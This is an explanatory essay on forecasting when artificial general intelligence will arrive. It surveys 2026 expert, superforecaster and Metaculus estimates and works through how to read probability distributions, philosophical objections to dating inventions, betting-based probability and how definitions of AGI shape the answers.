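# Whether and how experts should estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive

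## What is being asked, and the dates now on offer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all intellectual work. An estimate of its arrival date can be a year, a range of years, or a probability for each year. People in the field often call these estimates "timelines". The research group AI Impacts has collected them from AI researchers since 2016, and company heads, professional forecasters and small modelling groups now publish their own, some of them every few months. The dates run from 2027 to the end of the century. Some experts decline to give a date because they think nobody knows enough.

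Governments want dates because they have to decide what to prepare for and how fast. A training scheme or safety standard that takes ten years to put in place is of little use if AGI arrives in three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, is mainly for US executive agencies, Congress and the national security community, and secondarily for research funders and the AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), decades of progress could happen in years if AI systems speed up AI research, and experts' disagreement about whether that will happen creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers. Individuals want dates too, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviews the forecasts for non-experts.

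### Four ways to answer

An expert asked when artificial general intelligence will arrive can decline to answer, name a year, give a probability distribution over years, or say what would have to happen first.

A survey median counts only the people who gave a number, so those who declined to estimate are mostly invisible in the result. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet received some such refusals when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a further group said people know far too little to estimate it. The poll didn't ask when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but experts who are asked that could give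 the same reply.

Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with "AGI 2027", and he gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how Benaich will score it a year from now. Benaich scored two of his previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and his rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions. It also has no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether Benaich thinks 2027 is nearly certain or only more likely than 2028.

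A probability distribution over years gives the chance that AGI will arrive by each future year, and it can include a chance that AGI never arrives. It takes more effort to produce and read than a single-year estimate.

The remaining way to answer is to name a condition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives dates, but he has also listed what today's systems lack. He said in April that they do not learn continuously from new experience, have weak memory, and still make basic errors of logic (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch for such conditions. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own.

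Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough may still expect it soon. The outlet Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% held that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 52.4% held that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The first three figures total 66%, which together with the 52.4% exceeds 100% by about 18 points. At least 18% of the respondents must therefore believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away.

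### How to read a distribution

Take an invented expert who gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 80% by the end of 2100. Her figures are cumulative, so the 50% already contains the 10%. Subtraction gives the chance that she assigns to each period:

- up to 2030: 10%
- 2031 to 2040: 50 − 10 = 40%
- 2041 to 2100: 80 − 50 = 30%
- after 2100, or never: 100 − 80 = 20%

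Her median year is 2040, which means she gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then and would bet at even odds on either side of that date. A newspaper report that she "predicts AGI in 2040" would be wrong. If her 40% for the 2030s is spread evenly across the ten years, each year gets 4%. If 2040 gets the same share, she thinks it 96% likely that AGI arrives in some other year or not at all.

How informative the median is depends on how widely the probability is spread around it. On the same even-split assumption, she reaches 25% during 2034 and 75% at the end of 2090, so the middle half of her probability covers 56 years. Another expert could have the same median but a very different forecast, with nearly all the probability between 2035 and 2045. She can't give an average year instead, because "never" has no numerical value to average.

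A median can also move when the forecast contained no mistake. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else. She must drop the 10% she had placed on the years up to 2030 and scale up the remaining 90% to total 100%. Half of 90 is 45, so her new median is the date at which her old cumulative probability reached 10 + 45 = 55%. Her median is now the end of 2050, ten years later than before, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

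Published medians are often conditional, which also shifts the date. If someone asked her for the median year *given that* AGI arrives by 2100, she would discard the 20% she assigns to later or never and find the year by which her probability reaches 40%, half of the remaining 80%. That year is 2038. The same person with the same beliefs therefore gives an earlier median when the question includes this condition.

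When a whole group answers, disagreement among the members adds to each member's own uncertainty, and the group's median shows neither. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation across all the questions they asked their expert panel about AI.

### The estimates as of November 2026

The panel that Murphy and colleagues described belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute. It includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy on past short-range questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers on AGI from this spring.

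AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises it. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

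Metaculus is an online platform that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single software system that can, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. The latest forecast with a clear date comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Such distributions can be lopsided. In an undated snapshot of Metaculus's question about a "weakly general" system, the median was 3 September 2027 and the range ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, extending more than twice as far after the median as before it.

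The newest figures come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for two milestones of the group's own, computed largely by extending recent trends. Among company heads, Hassabis revised his estimate in October, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives his definition of AGI.

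| Who | What has to exist | Collected | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
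| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Impacts, published researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, HLMI) | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI Impacts, published researchers | Every occupation automatable (full automation of labour, FAOL) | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
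| Metaculus forecasters | One system that meets four conditions, robotic skill among them | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption | Lifland and colleagues |
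| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029, no probability given | Free Press Journal |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date needs the most care because it is a conditional median. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by the probability they gave the condition yields about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put an unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people. The panelists were also forecasting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

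Some of the spread in the table comes from differing definitions. The AI Impacts respondents expect every occupation to be automated 56 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a gap AI Impacts cannot fully explain. But definitions cannot explain all of the spread. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about a 20% chance that AI will beat a very good professional at most desk work by 2039. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a higher probability to a milestone that requires more ability, and does so for a date eleven years earlier.

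Some of that gap may reflect when people answered. On 5 November the research nonprofit METR published a report on the 11 weeks four of its researchers had spent inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there now runs very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models help with the work. Lifland and colleagues cite the report as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Outsiders can hardly check it, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the redactions and quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%,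 and worries that people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

The dates had already been moving unevenly before that. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and of two to three in October 2026. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. The AI Impacts median for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023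 and 2042 in the latest round. The Metaculus median moved the other way for a while, rising by two years in the year to February 2026.

Strong evidence ought to move a forecast, so all this movement could be learning, but learning doesn't easily explain why the disagreement persists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found most of them too slow, with company leaders only slightly too fast. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. That could reflect what company staff get to see, or who chooses to work there. Sarma and colleagues found that even within single organisations, people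 with similar training look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about dates. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters and judged none of their forecasts especially reliable.

A forecast such as "50% by 2033" doesn't show whether the forecaster relied on good evidence or a hunch. The experts who refuse to give a date think that none of the numbers in the table rests on knowledge.

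## The objection that an arrival date has no basis

Experts who decline to say when AGI will arrive tend to give one of three reasons. Some hold that nobody can foresee an invention. Others point to scientists who thought a breakthrough was decades away shortly before it happened. Still others object to assigning a probability, because an event that can happen only once has no frequency for a probability to describe. These arguments all count against giving a confident date, but people often mistakenly use them as reasons to think that AGI is far off.

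### Nobody can foresee an invention

The philosopher Karl Popper put the argument in its general form in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claim to predict the course of history. Shortened, his argument is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
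3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The objection depends mostly on premise 2. Anyone who could state today the theory that physicists will discover in 2040 would already have discovered it. The same reasoning seems to apply to AGI. If it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, nobody can list those ideas, which makes it hard to say how long people will take to find them.

Popper did accept that an economist can predict what will follow if certain conditions hold. A Mises Wire article mentions a related defence of Marx, which is that Marx pointed to tendencies that are not inevitable, so he never made the unconditional predictions that Popper attacked. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 could defend her forecast in the same way, since she has not claimed that AGI will arrive by then.

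David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who builds on Popper, also rejects this defence. He calls a conclusion drawn from a good explanation a prediction, and a claim to know what nobody can yet know a prophecy. He thinks no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. Zender quotes this and gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that new discoveries were exceedingly unlikely ever to supplant the fundamental laws of physics. Quantum mechanics and relativity proved him wrong within years. Zender adds that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power, so they did not even consider it unlikely. By Deutsch's standard, "50% by 2040" and "1% by 2040" are both prophecies. In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker interviews Deutsch about the broader doctrine he opposes, that it is always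 rational to represent beliefs as probabilities.

People have already conceived of AGI, which was not true of nuclear power in 1900. They can't describe how AGI will work, but they can say roughly what it would do and ask whether it will exist by 2040. To answer, a forecaster has to know something about when a discovery will come without knowing what the discovery is.

It is sometimes possible to estimate how soon an event will happen without being able to predict exactly when. A woman who rolls a 20-sided die until she gets a 1 cannot foresee which roll will produce it, and nothing she sees along the way will help her. But each roll has a 5% chance, so the chance that she is still waiting after 14 rolls is 0.95 to the 14th power, or about 49%. She can therefore say that the 1 will more likely than not turn up within 14 rolls.

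She knows that her die has 20 sides, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AGI. A closer comparison is a forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and projected that supercomputers would be able to perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has worked on the dangers of AI since around 2000. Moravec could not have described the chips in those machines, because engineers had not yet designed them. Deutsch's rule implies that his forecast should have been impossible, since new knowledge strongly affected the outcome, but it was off by only two years in twenty-two.

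But Moravec also predicted human-level AI for about 2010, because he thought computers would match the human brain's computing power by then. That forecast failed. A regularity in computing power gives a date for AGI only if something reliable connects the two, and the connection Moravec assumed did not hold. Popper also worried that such forecasts rest on contingent trends rather than immutable laws (the terms come from a heading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). A trend can last for decades and then stop when the conditions behind it change. Regularities in the timing of inventions do exist, so forecasting inventions is not impossible in principle, but anyone who relies on one has to explain why it should continue and why it bears on AGI.

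Popper's argument is also strongest for technologies that depend on one missing idea. *Some examples of technology timelines* describes a different pattern in weather forecasting. Before the telegraph, scholars understood some things about the weather but could predict little. Prediction began once news of a storm could travel faster than the storm, and it improved so steadily that it is hard to say when it "became good". If AGI also comes through many small gains, its arrival date will not depend on a single unforeseeable insight.

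Ben Landau-Taylor's *Against AGI timelines* bases its objection on the historical record, unlike Popper's argument, which is logical. Landau-Taylor summarizes his case: "The history of technology development shows that you can't time things like this." One of his examples is spaceflight. The engineers who first speculated about it imagined some machines that people later built and many that nobody has built. Readers at the time would have had trouble telling which were which, and the same could be true of today's arguments about how AGI might come about.

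One reader of the essay objected that the unbuilt spacecraft would have cost a superpower its entire economic output and returned nothing, and that people knew this at the time. Another thought that spaceflight stalled because it had little near-term economic payoff, whereas AGI probably does have one. A third objection was that earlier forecasters of AI lacked widely usable systems to look at, a long record of measured gains and very large budgets behind the work. These differences make AGI a better candidate for forecasting than the technologies in Landau-Taylor's history, but they do not supply a method for estimating a date.

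A more damaging reply is that the essay makes a solid case against certainty about dates but gives no reason to avoid estimating them. If history shows that people are bad at predicting when inventions will arrive, a forecaster can respond by spreading her probability over more years. Landau-Taylor's history would count against Nathan Benaich's bare "AGI 2027", but much less against a distribution whose middle half covers several decades.

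### The experts closest to a breakthrough

Yudkowsky has his own argument that experts cannot see AGI coming. He published it in 2017 as "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". In outline:

1. An expert who sees no way to build something is in the same state of mind whether it is fifty years away or two.
2. Most experts who say that AGI is far away are reporting that state of mind, and have no model of future progress behind it.
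3. So their saying it tells a listener almost nothing about when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the first premise comes from people who were better placed than anyone else to predict a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if Wright and Fermi could not see these breakthroughs coming, people outside the leading projects had even less chance. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in the world are ready for it, but everyone else estimates how far away it is from what they themselves know.

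Experts may also misjudge because they work with this year's tools. Yudkowsky asked how many years it takes for something the whole research community can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer he got was five. A researcher who spends months getting a system to produce a result knows how hard the work is now, but has no comparable experience of how hard it will be with the tools available five years later.

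Yudkowsky supports the second premise with a story from a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One feat was having a robot put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%.

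Yudkowsky acknowledges that the prediction about Winograd schemas had not failed when he wrote, but his argument rests on the panelists' silence. Someone who can use a model of AI progress to rule out AGI for thirty years should easily be able to name something much smaller that won't happen in two. The panelists' hesitation suggests that they had never worked out what their view ruled out. But this was one panel, and experts put on the spot may hesitate for other reasons, including fear of being quoted if they turn out to be wrong.

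The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky chose them knowing how they ended. A critic could counter the Wright brothers example with flying cars, which enthusiasts expected and never got. Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection. He notes that people also said flight was decades away when it *was* decades away, and they were right, but he claims they would have said so whether or not it was true.

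How much an expert's "fifty years" should move a listener depends on how much more often experts say it when a breakthrough is far off than when it is near. If they say it 90% of the time in both cases, it is no evidence at all. If they say it 90% of the time when the breakthrough is far off but only 60% of the time when it is near, the statement is 90/60 = 1.5 times as likely in the first case, and a listener who began at even odds should now put the chance of "far off" at 60%. Two famous mistakes show that experts sometimes say it when a breakthrough is near, but not that they say it as often as when one is far off.

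Wright also gave a single number, fifty years, when a probability distribution would have been a better forecast. If he had meant that flight had a 2% chance of arriving each year, which makes the average wait fifty years, he would have given it about a 4% chance of arriving within two years. Its arrival would then have been surprising but consistent with his forecast. Similarly, the woman with the 20-sided die is always right to expect to need another 20 rolls on average, even just before she rolls the 1.

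The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky explains the difference by saying that people look to each other to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed. A fire alarm solves this because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI before AGI itself is running, because every earlier sign will be open to argument.

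Nine years later, the estimates still run from 2027 to the end of the century, as he would have expected. But they could be just as scattered if AGI were fifty years away, so the scatter doesn't show how far away AGI is.

Yudkowsky argues that if experts would feel the same two years before AGI as fifty years before it, their failure to see it coming is not evidence that it is far off. He says explicitly that he is not claiming AGI is imminent, but he thinks work on making AI safe should begin regardless. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people learn that aliens will land in thirty years and start preparing straight away.

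Yudkowsky declines to give a date. In "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" (2021), an imagined dialogue that is mostly about forecasts based on the computing power of brains, the character who speaks for him calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that if he turned his intuitions into stated probabilities and relied on them, they would be "stupider than my intuitions". He adds that, in his experience, thinking about AGI dates has not been good for people's mental health. His reason differs from Popper's, because he claims only that forcing out a number would make his own thinking worse, not that there is nothing to estimate.

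In the same passage, Yudkowsky concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky has also offered the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Yudkowsky accepts that people who plan and act give more weight to some futures than to others, whether or not they admit it. Someone who won't name a year still has to decide whether to start a ten-year project. Keeping the number private may protect her judgement, as Yudkowsky hopes it will protect his, but it also prevents others from checking that judgement or learning from its mistakes.

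### What a probability for a single event means

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and do not discuss when AGI will arrive. They distinguish three ways to arrive at a probability. An inductive probability comes from the record of similar past events, as when an insurer works out how many drivers will crash this year from how many crashed in earlier years. A deductive probability comes from a theory, as when an astronomer calculates from the laws of motion whether an asteroid is likely to hit the Earth. A subjective probability comes from somebody's judgement, with neither a record nor a theory to support it. Their argument, put in general terms, is:

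1. A probability should guide government policy only if past cases or a well-supported theory stand behind it.
2. AI-caused extinction has no comparable past cases, and no theory yields its probability.
3. The published probabilities are therefore subjective judgements, and governments should not base policy on them.

Critics describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A number looks more like a measurement than the sentence "I am quite worried" does, even if both come from the same feeling.

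The argument also applies to AGI dates. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus product manager Molly Hickman reads them as ruling out forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events for any system that is not "purely physical". The arrival of the first AGI fits that description, since it will happen only once and people will decide when. But evidence about AGI's arrival is easier to get than evidence about extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would concern today's technology rather than the future kind people fear. For arrival dates, researchers can at least measure each year which tasks AI systems complete. The weak point is the inference from those measurements to AGI, because there is no past case to base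 it on.

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and hold that a probability for a one-off event has no meaning, because the event can't be repeated to see how often it happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered this objection in the 1920s and 1930s by defining a person's probability in terms of the bets they would choose.

Suppose someone offers an expert a choice of two tickets. The first pays $1,000 at the end of 2036 if AGI exists by then, under a definition they have both accepted. The second pays $1,000 on the same day if somebody draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls.

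- With 10 red balls in the urn, she takes the AGI ticket. She must think AGI by 2036 more than 10% likely.
- With 60 red balls, she takes the urn ticket. She must think it less than 60% likely.
- With 30 red balls, she goes back to the AGI ticket.
- With 40 red balls, she doesn't mind which ticket she gets.

Her probability is 40%, the point at which she would switch from one ticket to the other. Anyone can find this out by asking her, without having to imagine a hundred worlds in which AGI arrives in forty of them. Both tickets pay the same prize on the same date, so her answer doesn't depend on how much she likes money or how patient she is.

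This test can misstate her belief about AGI because the prize may be worth less to her in a world with AGI, where everybody might be rich or dead. Say she believes that AGI by 2036 is 40% likely and that $1,000 would be worth only half as much to her if it came. The AGI ticket pays only in that world, so its value to her is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of a full prize. Getting $1,000 for sure would be worth (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.8. She will be indifferent between the AGI ticket and the urn when the urn's chance times 0.8 equals 0.2, which happens at 25 red balls. Anyone who inferred her belief from her choice would put it at 25% instead of 40%. The test measures her belief correctly only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not AGI arrives.

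Ramsey and de Finetti also showed why such numbers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the expert gives 40% to AGI by the end of 2036 and 70% to no AGI by then. She would accept $40 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and $70 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $110 and gets back $100, so she loses $10 whether or not AGI arrives. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *Cooking the Dutch Books* explains how they use it to argue that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability can end up with a guaranteed loss.

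This answers the charge that a one-off probability is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any particular probability is a good one. An expert who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60% chance of not arriving by then is just as consistent as a colleague who says 2% and 98%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything Ramsey and de Finetti proved and still call the numbers too unreliable for policy. Hickman's practical answer is that people who state probabilities can be held to account, because others can track whose predictions about AI come true.

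Alexander discusses the same dispute in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and his examples include whether people will land on Mars before 2050. To describe the opposing view, he uses an urn of 400 white and 600 black balls, a case where everybody agrees that a probability makes sense. One of his replies is that a probability does not describe how much information the speaker has, and does not have to.

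For example, a laboratory might have tossed one coin thousands of times and found that it lands heads half the time. A second coin is bent so that it lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the first coin's chance of heads stays at 50%. The second coin is now 90% likely to be the kind that favours heads, so its chance of landing heads again is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%. Both 50% estimates were correct, but the second was based on so little evidence that a single toss changed it substantially.

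A 40% chance of AGI by 2036 is more like a 50% chance of heads on a bent coin whose bias is unknown. An expert can honestly give that estimate on thin evidence. To find out how thin the evidence is, a reader has to ask her a second question, such as what she would need to see next year to raise the estimate to 60%.

The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* responds to five of Alexander's arguments, but its hosts say they are not defending the idea that probabilities must be frequencies. They emphasise being explicit about assumptions, which is a fair demand to make of AGI forecasts. The 82% above followed from a stated assumption about how the coin was bent. A forecast of "40% by 2036" depends just as much on assumptions, for example about whether current methods will be enough, but the number alone doesn't reveal them.

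Another way to make decisions without probabilities is Popperian. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes that people suggest several actions, invite criticism of each, and choose the one that survives best. If more than one survives, the process continues. This works well when some plan is sensible whatever the arrival date, but less well when the best plan depends on the date. For example, a critic can object that a slow training scheme will come too late. To decide how much that objection matters, a government has to weigh, if only roughly, the probability of an early arrival.

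### Giving an interval instead

Experts can also decline to give a single number without staying silent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' subjective judgement may be the best available evidence on catastrophic risk, but points out that policymakers can ask for things other than probabilities. A probability interval is close to a single probability, but it lets the expert acknowledge that the evidence doesn't determine one.

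An expert who gives an interval would have no single point at which she switches from one ticket to the other. She might prefer the AGI ticket when the urn holds 15 red balls or fewer, prefer the urn when it holds 60 or more, and have no settled preference in between. Her probability for AGI by 2036 is then 15 to 60%. She would pay up to $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then. She would pay up to $40 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't, because her probability of no AGI is 40 to 85%. She would therefore pay at most $55 for both tickets, which together are certain to pay $100, so using an interval does not expose her to the guaranteed loss described above.

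An interval of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. For example, an expert might put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 15% and 60%, and a hypothetical programme might save a country $100 million if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. If the programme costs $10 million, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, which includes the whole interval. If it costs $70 million, the probability would have to exceed 70%, which is higher than any value in the interval. The interval fails to settle the decision only if the cost is between $15 million and $60 million. The government must then find more evidence or use another rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

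A very wide interval can be honest, but it is useless. An expert who claimed to know nothing about when AGI will arrive would have to give a probability of 0 to 100%. That interval would settle no decision, and no ordinary evidence would narrow it, because it allows every possible opinion, including those too extreme for the evidence to shift. Few people who refuse to give a date are in this position. Most of them would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red balls than on AGI arriving by next Tuesday, so they already have an upper limit on the probability for next Tuesday. The same questions about 2036 and 2100 would produce limits for those years, even if the limits were far apart.

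### Why uncertainty does not favour a late date

Not knowing when AGI will arrive doesn't show that it is far off, though people often make that inference. Alexander calls a similar mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone argues that the effects of AI are completely unpredictable and concludes that everything will be fine. Uncertainty about the date doesn't show that AGI will arrive soon either, since someone who can't rule out 2028 hasn't shown that it is likely.

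The fallacy is tempting because a late date feels modest and an early one feels bold. One of Landau-Taylor's readers disputes that impression. He disagrees with people who give AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, but he would not call them overconfident for that alone, because he sees no standard distribution that they needed special confidence to override: "There is no default!" He also notes that Landau-Taylor himself considers the arguments for late dates as sketchy as those for early ones.

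In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, a character named Humbali tries to construct such a default. Humbali argues that anyone with an early date should allow for being wrong by spreading the probability over more years, which pushes the median later. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast that is spread out much further, with a median 50,000 years from now. By Humbali's reasoning, this forecast should be extremely modest. But if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the forecast gives it only about a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. General doubt gives someone with this forecast no more reason to move the median later than to move it earlier.

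Even two people who try to assume nothing about when AGI will arrive can give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of five. Suppose they know only that it will arrive between one and a hundred years from now. One treats every year as equally likely and gives about a 9% chance that it comes within ten years. The other treats every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that one to two years is as likely as two to four. The wait grows tenfold from one year to ten, and tenfold again from ten to a hundred, so she gives a 50% chance that it comes within ten years.

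The date that sounds neutral is usually the one respected people currently give, and it changes over time. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's report for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and people who expected it in the 2020s looked rash. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates mostly come from people who expect current methods to fail. Those later dates still have considerable support among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose conditional median is 2050. A forecaster who adopted the respectable date, in 2020 or now, would be copying other people's estimates and any mistakes in them.

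A confident denial therefore needs evidence, just as a confident forecast does. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives an arrival estimate in its title, which puts the probability of AGI before 2030 at or near zero. In the discussion below it, one reader offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Anyone taking the bet would first have to agree with him on what counts as AGI.

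## Defining the event and wording the question

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. Those asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap came almost entirely from the way it asked.

### What each definition requires

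Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because they thought a familiar term would tie their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody can say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" too, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions most people work in.

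AI Impacts kept the name but changed "most professions" to "every task". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI Impacts told respondents to exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. A machine that could do all desk work but couldn't wire a house would not qualify. Full automation of labour (FAOL) has nearly the same definition, applied to occupations instead of tasks.

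Metaculus replaces the general description with tests. For a "weakly general" system, a single program has to pass four of them:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win a silver prize in the Loebner competition, a contest in passing as human
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that one of Yudkowsky's panelists named
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
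- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

For its main question, about a "general" system, Metaculus adds a robotics requirement. The system has to pass the two-hour conversation test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

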